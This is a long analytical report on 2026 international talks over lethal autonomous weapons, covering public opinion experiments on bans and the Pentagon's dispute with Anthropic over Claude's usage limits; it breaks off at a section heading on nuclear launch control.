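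The positions of France and Germany look different depending on how they are classified. On 22 October 2026 both joined a call by 50 states, led by Ireland, for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Less than four weeks later, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that the two countries and the United Kingdom were proposing negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be binding. After the conference, the Guardian listed all three among the governments that wanted a non-binding agreement, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Coyle's account is the easiest to reconcile with the other two, because a government can want negotiations to start on a strict timetable and still refuse to promise to be bound by the result.

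If France and Germany did retreat between October and November, they are the best candidates for governments that became more cautious because autonomous weapons were being used more. Both are rearming and can see what drones have done in Ukraine. But they would also have retreated if they were looking for wording that Washington would accept, and press reports of their proposals are not enough to rule out either explanation.

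### From a pre-emptive ban to partial prohibition

The campaigners of 2013 wanted a pre-emptive ban. Most governments that favour a treaty now want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC had already adopted its proposal to prohibit two kinds and restrict the rest in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The war was therefore not the origin of this more modest aim, though the timing of later appeals suggests it may have helped the aim to spread.

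In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly appealed for "specific prohibitions and restrictions". They asked world leaders to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026. When the two organisations renewed their appeal in August 2026, the deadline was four months away and negotiations had not begun. The renewed appeal still called for binding rules but dropped the specific deadline. Austria's delegate, in a United Nations transcript from September, described it as a request to finish "as soon as possible".

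The ICRC's language about human control changed even less. In 2023 the two leaders wrote that people must act now to preserve human control over the use of force. The headline of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the Review Conference, uses almost the same words but adds "meaningful" before "human control". The adjective allows for systems that people supervise without approving each attack.

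Supporters of a treaty have changed more in how they describe the weapons. Brazil's delegate told the conference that "these are not weapons of the future" and that governments were late in regulating them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said the risks "are now our reality". The conference opened four months after the strike in Zaporizhzhia, and one of the institute's staff cited reports of early use in Ukraine as evidence that the weapons were no longer science fiction.

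Campaigners did not conclude that it was too late for a ban. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists said that armies had deployed autonomous drones in a few places but not yet widely, and Pope Leo XIV and advocacy groups urged action before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. Campaigners have in effect moved their deadline for a ban from first use to widespread use. The new deadline is more defensible than the 2018 warning, but it also lets them issue the same warning after each new deployment.

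### The expert group's text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Reuters had reported the same day that American and Russian resistance might prevent any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, called the text "a monumental result". It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons. It requires enough control and human judgement to comply with that law, and calls for measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The group asked the Review Conference to endorse these elements and to decide by consensus how work should continue.

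Austria's delegate said the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations" because a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. According to NV's summary of a Washington Post investigation, those delegations were the American and Russian ones. Diplomats and lawyers from the two countries spent roughly 15 hours behind closed doors going through the draft and removing a series of safeguards. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller teams struggled to keep up. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer its questions.

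| Language reportedly removed | What its removal changes |
|---|---|
| Systems must work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way | Weakens the basis for the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons |
| Users must take ethical considerations into account | Leaves legal compliance as the main standard |
| People must verify targets identified by AI before a strike | Leaves room for weapons that select and attack without such a check |

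The last deletion matters most. A rule that people must verify every target identified by AI would in effect have banned autonomous target selection, so governments opposed to a ban had an obvious reason to delete it.

Coyle said the changes "could mean machines can make life‑and‑death decisions without human control". This somewhat overstates them, because the adopted version still requires control and human judgement. People must also still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which preserves part of the idea of predictability. But the adopted version is less precise. A commander could satisfy it by setting limits beforehand, whereas the deleted sentence would have required someone to look at each target.

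The same deletion is also the best diplomatic sign that use has created dependence, though that use was not in Ukraine. The Washington Post reports that American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran. If each target took a person ten minutes to verify, the checks would take about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock. The Guardian, citing investigative reports, writes that the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, ten-minute checks would occupy about 167 people at any moment. The ten minutes are an assumption, but the work of human verification grows with the number of targets, and an army that has planned around the higher number has more to lose from a rule requiring it.

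However, nobody has published the American delegation's reasons. Its lawyers may have objected because the sentence went beyond existing law. The United States had made the same complaint about new rules before any chatbot selected targets.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments arrived in Geneva on 16 November with several competing proposals for what the expert group should do next.

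| Proposal | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | A draft protocol, which would bind the states that joined it |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee handling the subject | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | A draft protocol |
| France, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to Coyle | Not reported | An instrument, binding or not |
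| United States | Five years | A non-binding agreement |
| Russia, in September | Not specified | A further forum for discussion |
| **Mandate adopted on 21 November** | **Two years, 2027 and 2028** | **An instrument, binding or not** |

The adopted mandate used Schialer's timetable but left the outcome open, as the European compromise had. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, had told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. On that estimate, two years would be more than enough if states wanted a treaty.

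Russia spent much of the week on procedural disputes. On the first day it blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from speaking. On the last day there was another quarrel, over the exclusion of several countries that are not members of the convention, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair.

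Diplomats inside the talks told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The two governments may have wanted a similar result, but the United States tried to replace a treaty with something weaker, while Russia tried to use up the time for reaching any agreement. The talks ran through the night until just before five on Saturday morning.

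The people involved disagreed about whether the result was a failure. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss foreign ministry's description of it as "a significant step forward" alongside a news report that calls it a minimal consensus. Switzerland had chaired the conference and had an interest in presenting the result favourably. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it an achievement but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International complained of another two years' delay.

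According to Jurist, the expert group will draft the provisions first and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol. This order may help drafters settle technical questions without arguing about legal form. It also lets an opponent weaken each provision on the ground that it might become law, and still refuse to make it law once drafting is finished.

### Ukraine's openness and Russia's resistance

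Ukraine and Russia have the most experience of drones with growing autonomy. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, Ukraine, other European and NATO-aligned governments, China and Iran said in November 2026 that they supported or were open to a new protocol. Ukraine's position suggests that heavy use does not by itself turn governments against a treaty.

Ukraine's reported openness to a protocol is an exception to the simplest version of the claim that mass adoption closes the time for agreeing bans, but the evidence is a single second-hand sentence. Openness to a protocol also does not commit Ukraine to any particular terms. It could accept a ban on weapons that select people, which its own rules already restrict, and reject any limit on interceptors that defend its cities. Because Russia was certain to object, Ukraine could also take a popular position without immediately giving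 anything up. In June, Ukrainian officials were discussing how to relax their domestic rules, so openness to a protocol in Geneva did not necessarily mean caution about human control at home.

Under the payoff model, Ukraine could have a more sincere reason to support a ban. It gains from autonomous drones because it is short of soldiers, but Russia has more factories and launches many of its weapons at Ukrainian towns. If Ukraine expects to lose more from Russia's use than it gains from its own, a ban that both sides kept would suit it even after years of use. However, Ukraine would find it hard to trust Russia to keep the ban.

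Russia's resistance to a treaty is equally poor evidence that using autonomous weapons changes states' positions, since Russia was already resisting one in 2018. In September 2026 its delegate still called the CCW the best place to discuss these weapons and said that moving the discussion to another forum would be counterproductive. The delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Experience in Ukraine may have strengthened that belief, but it didn't change Russia's position on a treaty.

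### Rival explanations for the deadlock

The CCW's consensus rule, which lets any one state block a decision, explains much of the outcome. The convention's latest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003, ten years before the campaign began, and in that time it failed to agree a ban on cluster munitions. With that record, it might well have failed on autonomous weapons without any drone war. In the October vote in New York, five opponents could not prevent 163 states from calling for negotiations, but in Geneva three weeks later any one of the five could block such a call.

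But a voting rule explains only how opposition leads to deadlock, not why Russia, Israel and the United States object.

Great-power hostility is a weaker explanation than one might expect. In September 2026 Washington and Moscow were both deleting safeguards from the same document, whereas if enmity between them were the main obstacle, each should have been blocking what the other wanted. The American delegation also said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the conference, so rivalry had not ended all discussion between the powers. Tegmark, in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), points out that disarmament has succeeded in times of deep hostility, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 is one example. Hostility probably made the meeting slower and angrier,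 especially over the European Union's right to speak.

Opposition to a treaty predates the war, which is the strongest argument against blaming the war for it. The same three governments led that opposition before and after 2022, with the same argument about existing law. Governments that mention the battlefield usually do so to argue for a treaty. Austria told the September meeting that rapid adoption of the technology left "no more time to dwell", and Brazil made much the same case in November. Opponents may avoid citing the weapons' military value in public, so their silence about Ukraine is weak evidence that the war did not influence them.

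Even a complete record of states' positions could not show whether the use of autonomous weapons changed those positions. The war, Trump's return, advances in AI and worsening relations between Russia and the West all fell within the same few years, so the effect of use cannot be separated from the effects of these events. Use could also have hardened the views of governments that already opposed a treaty outright in 2018 without changing their votes. And the United States or Russia might have softened its position by 2026 if the weapons had not been deployed.

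The original opposition came before the use of autonomous weapons, so use did not cause it. Support in the First Committee was about as high in 2026 as in 2023, so use did not cause a general collapse in support either. Nor do the differences between governments match their experience of the weapons. According to the Guardian, Ukraine was open to a protocol, while Japan and South Korea, which were not fighting drone wars, preferred a non-binding agreement. Expected military advantage explains this pattern better than dependence on the weapons does, as it did for aircraft in 1907.

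### Blanchard's case against "ban or bust"

The discussion so far has compared governments only on whether they will negotiate a binding treaty. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard objects to this approach, arguing that a "ban or bust" mentality has narrowed the debate to two outcomes when officials are privately weighing many. Drawing on research with a SIPRI colleague, Blanchard reports that officials differ over how restrictive rules should be, whether the rules should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether a treaty, a political declaration or continued dialogue would do most to change behaviour.

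Officials also disagree about pace. Some fear a modest agreement would exhaust the political will for a serious one. Others regard a declaration, or guidance on how existing law applies, as a first step that could shape conduct and later become binding. The guiding principles that CCW members agreed in 2019, which affirmed that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, are a precedent for small steps.

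Blanchard leaves open whether a subtler debate would produce agreement. Governments might discover that they have more in common than they thought, or that their aims are too varied to combine, and official statements are too brief and guarded to show which. The conference has since provided some evidence for both. Members agreed on a text and a timetable, which a strict choice between a ban and nothing would have prevented, but they did so by leaving out the points on which they differed most.

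Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, said before the conference that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", as Løvold reports. The coalition has reason to worry about a weak text, since states could cite it for years as proof that they had dealt with the problem. But under the CCW's rules, rejecting the compromise would have left the expert group with no mandate, and the coalition's supporters would have needed another forum ready.

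Voluntary guidelines could reduce harm, for instance by keeping autonomous weapons away from towns. They would not amount to a ban, because a government could drop them when a war went badly. Blanchard's argument therefore suggests that agreements short of a ban can be useful, but it does not show that the states most important to a ban could still agree to one.

Tegmark wants the majority to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Supporters could restore the sentences deleted in September and adopt them there by vote, though Russia, Israel and the United States could stay away. If supporters remain in the CCW, those three countries will be part of the talks until 2028 and able to delete the sentences again.

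## Survey experiments on how rivals' use changes support for a ban

Survey experiments can test one part of the claim, whether rivals' use of autonomous weapons changes support for a ban. Researchers divide people into groups at random, tell one group that a rival is building the weapon, and then ask every group the same question. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the news about the rival. Votes at the United Nations can't isolate the effect of the weapons in this way, because other events in the same years also affected them.

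Public opinion also matters to the legal case for a ban. The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls showing public opposition as evidence that autonomous weapons would breach the clause.

### Opinion polls before and during the war

In the year the campaign began, 55 per cent of Americans in a YouGov poll opposed autonomous weapons. Carpenter, the political scientist who ran the poll, reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) that opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops.

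The polling company Ipsos later asked similar questions in more than twenty countries, mostly on behalf of the campaign. Opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56 per cent in January 2017 to 61 per cent in late 2018, though the set of countries also changed, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of ...* (2019). Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that about two years later, 61 per cent of 20,505 adults in 28 countries were opposed and 21 per cent were supportive. In that poll, majorities were opposed in Russia (58 per cent), the United States (55), China (53) and Israel (53), according to Stop Killer Robots.

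All three polls came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the autumn of 2024, Ipsos polled another 20,025 adults in 27 countries, not including Russia or Ukraine, this time for the advocacy group Lex International. The announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method but gives no results. The published Ipsos figures therefore cannot show whether the war changed opinions.

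A survey from January 2026 gives a better view of opinion during the war. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least accepted use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Rating a "defense system" as appropriate is easier than supporting a lethal autonomous weapon, so this result doesn't show that opposition has softened since the Ipsos polls.

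The same survey offers a weak test of whether fear of Russia makes people more willing to accept military AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less were only very slightly more supportive of the six uses taken together. One point less trust on a seven-point scale went with about 0.05 of a point more support, which implies a gap of roughly 0.3 of a point between people with complete trust and people with none. The estimate for Finland, which borders Russia, was the same as for Spain. These are correlations, and Jungherr and colleagues did not vary what respondents heard about any rival.

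### News that rivals are building the weapon

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question but added circumstances in which the United States might want the weapons. Opposition depended heavily on those circumstances. Horowitz later told an audience at Colgate University that once people hear that adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away", according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

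In the most recent American figures, a majority supports developing autonomous weapons if other countries do so first, but almost a third of people still object. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation concerned with technological competition, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that when the question set no condition, 39 per cent were in favour of the United States developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 per cent were against. If other countries developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against.

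The Gallup result is also not a proper experiment, since Vigers and Lall do not describe randomly dividing respondents. People who have just answered a general question may take a second, conditional question as an invitation to reconsider, so the 14 points could overstate the effect of the same news on its own.

Neither survey question mentioned a treaty. *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, comes closest to testing the claim about bans. Hearing that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons made respondents more supportive of the weapons, but competition from other countries did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

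This combination makes sense if people see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. They can want their own country to match a rival's weapons and also want a treaty that removes them from both. If governments reasoned the same way, a rival's progress would speed up the arms race without ending the chance to agree a ban. The result is tentative because an experiment of this size can miss a small effect, and "global cooperation" is vaguer and easier to support than a ban with inspectors.

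The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to the weapons, but this does not easily explain why news about allies had an effect, since an ally's drones are hardly a threat. Some respondents may instead have taken an ally's interest as a sign that the weapons were useful or normal. That would fit Bode and Huelss's argument that practice changes what people find acceptable, and it would mean that adoption can spread support for the weapons even between countries that do not fear each other.

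Most Americans still favour a ban after hearing the case against one. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults and showed them arguments on both sides. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that limits could give enemies an advantage. Even so, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

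This figure and Gallup's 53 per cent add up to 127 per cent, so if both are accurate, at least 27 per cent of American adults would support building the weapons if others did so first and would also like a treaty against them. The overlap is only approximate because the questions were worded differently.

The Maryland survey has two limitations as evidence about rivals. All respondents saw the same briefing, so nobody can tell how much the argument about enemies reduced support for the treaty. The question also included an agency to enforce the ban, which removed much of the worry about cheating that makes real governments hesitate. Support had fallen seven points from 81 per cent in March 2024, which is probably more than sampling error. But drones became more autonomous and American politics changed over the same seventeen months, so the cause of the drop is as uncertain as the cause of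 the change in American votes at the United Nations.

### Evidence that the weapon makes fewer mistakes

Using a weapon can also change opinion by showing how well it performs. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose software does. The researchers varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

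The table gives the results as odds ratios, each comparing a group with the one in the row above. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who do not, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one group as in the other. The 7 per cent is the only share the researchers report, and the others are approximate figures calculated from the ratios.

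| What people read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio for choosing the autonomous drone | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.0 | about 13% |
| The piloted drone's risk is modestly higher | 10.2 | about 61% |
| The piloted drone's risk is much higher | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned overwhelming rejection into majority support. A much larger advantage added little, and about a third of respondents still preferred the pilot even when they knew the pilot was considerably more likely to kill civilians by mistake. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found a similar mixture in two surveys of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but some people's views depended on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians.

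Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also told one group that both drones were equally risky and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This information made no significant difference to support. People who were more concerned about human dignity tended to prefer the piloted drone, but many people set that concern aside when the autonomous drone was safer.

In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report a further experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect on support. This is evidence against the idea that facing a hostile state is enough to make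 people accept autonomous weapons, but the experiment did not vary whether the enemy had such weapons.

If these reactions carry over to real wars, the effect of use on public opinion will depend on how well the weapons perform. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that limits may be unsustainable if autonomous weapons become better than people at telling soldiers from civilians. So far the war in Ukraine has given the public little reason to think they are better. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia flew into a wall, and nobody has published error rates that could be compared with pilots'.

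### Why polls and experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what people assume about accuracy when a poll doesn't tell them. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 300 other Americans the Nigerian scenario without any figures and asked them to guess the risk of misidentification. On average they guessed about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Many people who reject autonomous weapons in polls without such figures may therefore be rejecting weapons they believe are inaccurate. These beliefs may not be very firm. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative American sample and found that varying a system's autonomy did little to change trust in its reliability.

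People may also take assumptions from science fiction. Young and Carpenter (2018) tested its influence on opinions about killer robots in a survey experiment, and they give the answer in their title as "Yes and No". Their experiment is not evidence about how rivals' use of these weapons changes support for a ban.

Polls and experiments also offer respondents different choices. A pacifist asked about autonomous weapons in general can oppose them, and the poll counts that as opposition to autonomy. In the Nigerian scenario, the same person has to choose between two drones and cannot reject the strike, even if that is the answer they would most like to give. This design separates the objection to autonomy from the objection to killing.

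People may not know their own reasons very well. In the Ipsos poll of 2020–21, 66 per cent of opponents said letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable. But in the Nigerian experiment, the promise of accountability did not change people's views, while a modest difference in error rates changed them a great deal. The moral objection may still be sincere, but some people seem to think killing fewer civilians by mistake is morally more important.

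Experimenters also decide which facts respondents hear. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had told respondents about the weapons' military advantages but left out their side effects and the moral concerns. Horowitz's experiment shows that people can become more favourable to the weapons, but it doesn't show where opinion would settle after a public debate that included campaigners. The Maryland survey presented both sides and then found strong support for a treaty.

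Some poll results seem to conflict only because respondents were asked different questions. In October 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their own country should work towards an international ban, and 73 per cent said yes (Human Rights Watch, *Europe poll supports killer robots ban*, 2019). Someone can say yes and still want their army to have the weapons until a ban exists. Support for the weapons is therefore a poor measure of support for a ban, and the first can change without the second.

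### From respondents to negotiators

The experiments on rivals mostly concern weapons in development, whereas the claim that mass adoption closes the time for agreeing bans is about weapons in large-scale use. People might react more strongly to seeing China destroy a neighbour's army with a weapon than to reading that China is developing it, because the threat is more vivid. Or they might turn against the weapon because they also see its victims. An experiment could test this by showing some respondents footage or reports of a rival's attacks and then asking all respondents about a treaty with specified inspections.

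Most participants in these experiments are American, and few have any experience of war. They answer within minutes of reading about an imaginary strike. Ukrainians' and Russians' experience would be most informative, but none of the surveys described here includes Ukrainians, who have lived with both sides' drones for years. Russians appear only in the Ipsos polls taken before the full-scale invasion.

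Governments negotiate treaties, and their positions can differ from public opinion. In late 2018, 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed autonomous weapons, a few months after their government had argued in Geneva against opening negotiations. The US government opposes a binding treaty, although three-quarters of Americans in the Maryland survey wanted one. Public opinion could still matter if voters cared enough to punish a government for ignoring it, but few people are likely to choose a president on this issue.

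Officials may also react to a rival's weapons differently from the public. They see intelligence that survey respondents don't, and they will be held responsible if their forces are unprepared. Both could make them more sensitive to a rival's progress and less willing to trust a treaty. However, active-duty troops in Carpenter's 2013 poll were more opposed to autonomous weapons than civilians were, though none of them had yet faced an enemy with such weapons.

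## Limits on military AI tested after adoption

A few recent cases show how officials treat a limit on AI when their own forces already use the technology. In the best documented, the American Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over what the military could do with the model. The military was already using Claude to find targets.

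### Software that proposes targets

Targeting software combines intelligence such as phone records, drone video and satellite images, picks out people or objects that fit a pattern, and ranks them for an officer to approve. It does not fire anything, and because a person approves each target, it does not by itself make a weapon autonomous under the Geneva draft. The value of that approval depends on how much time the officer has and what the officer can see.

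In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli army system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the full list in about 206 hours. If the error rate held throughout, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

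Abraham's account rests on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which it said analysts must check independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to audit the list. The figures are also easy to misread, since a person who was marked was not necessarily attacked.

The Washington Post reported that Claude helped to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran. The figure does not show how many of those targets were struck, or how many of them officers would have found anyway. It is good evidence that the American military relies on such software, but it reveals little about how carefully people check what the software proposes.

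### Directive 3000.09 and the memo of January 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Software that only proposes targets to an officer does not need this review.

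By contrast, in the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the memorandum's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

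Hegseth made dependence on AI a goal, whereas armies usually come to depend on a technology gradually. He told the department to redesign its ways of working as if current AI had existed when they were first devised. Officials must review funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and decide which AI systems to keep funding based mainly on their usage and effect. A force that carried out these orders would find it hard to go back, because the older procedures would no longer exist.

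Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing and certification among the possible causes of delay in fielding. Because Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy rather than statute, the board's authority could, on its face, extend to the directive's reviews. The memo does not name the directive or order anyone to field weapons without human judgement.

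The dispute arose from a provision in which Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

### Anthropic's two limits

The military had been using Claude since 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, lists them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

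On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing in a public statement that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was therefore narrower than an AI red line, because the company was refusing to supply its product for a job it thought the product could not yet do.

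The department replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it objected to letting a supplier decide. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a department that did not trust the company could stop buying from it.

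Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. No American company had received that designation before, the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and no later than 2 September, 180 days after the order. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

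Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Three judges refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on |
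| August | Federal district court, San Francisco | The court found the first designation to be "unlawful retaliation" |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | The judges upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The judges in Washington gave the war some weight. In their April order, as quoted on longform.social, they weighed Anthropic's interests, which they thought "primarily financial", against judicial interference in how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". In September the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk.

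Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the California judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, while the Washington court applied a different law on procurement. Neither court was deciding whether the two limits were wise. The Washington ruling in September left the second designation in force, so Anthropic's victory in California did not return Claude to Pentagon work. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was considering further review of that ruling, and the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling from August.

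Other suppliers accepted the department's terms. *AI AND THE DOD*, a newsletter post by garymarklevin, reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI kept at least one written limit. The part of its agreement that it published bars the department from using its AI to direct autonomous weapons where law or departmental policy requires human control. But the department writes its own policy, so it could loosen that limit without asking OpenAI.

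### Whether dependence explains the refusal

At first sight, the dispute fits the second step of the claim. The department bought Claude under terms that apparently included the two limits, came to rely on it, and then demanded that the limits be removed. The Trump administration signed the 2025 contract itself, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal.

However, the payoff model suggests that dependence on Claude should have made the department more willing to accept the limits. If it really had no plans for the two forbidden uses, keeping the limits would hardly have affected it. Rejecting them meant replacing software it was using in a war, and the newsletter post describes Anthropic's products as difficult to remove from classified networks. An army that depends on a company has a reason to accept the company's conditions, and one with no other supplier would probably have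 done so. A treaty banning a weapon is different, because a state that depends on the weapon has a reason to refuse.

The department had taken care not to depend on any one company. In the January memo, Hegseth required systems with interchangeable parts so that the military could replace components "at commercial velocity". With eight other suppliers available, *k* was high for AI in general but tolerable for Claude, and the department could drop the supplier to escape the limit. The episode therefore suggests that one company cannot hold a limit alone, but it is weaker evidence that a government would reject the same limit if it applied to every supplier and every rival.

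Reliance may still have mattered because the more of its work an army hands to one company's software, the more damage that company could do by changing its terms in the middle of a war. The government made nearly this argument when it warned of new red lines. A treaty would not raise the same worry, since a government consents to its terms and can usually withdraw. The worry was also not wholly new in 2026, because any army would dislike a supplier with a veto.

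The department may also have wanted the forbidden uses, or expected to want them soon. Its statement about Claude describes its present intentions, and it was starting a project to use AI agents along the kill chain. In that case, the limits would have deprived the department of *b*, the benefit it expected, and it refused them for that reason. The public documents do not show how much of the refusal came from this and how much from the principle of who decides.

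### Human control over nuclear launch

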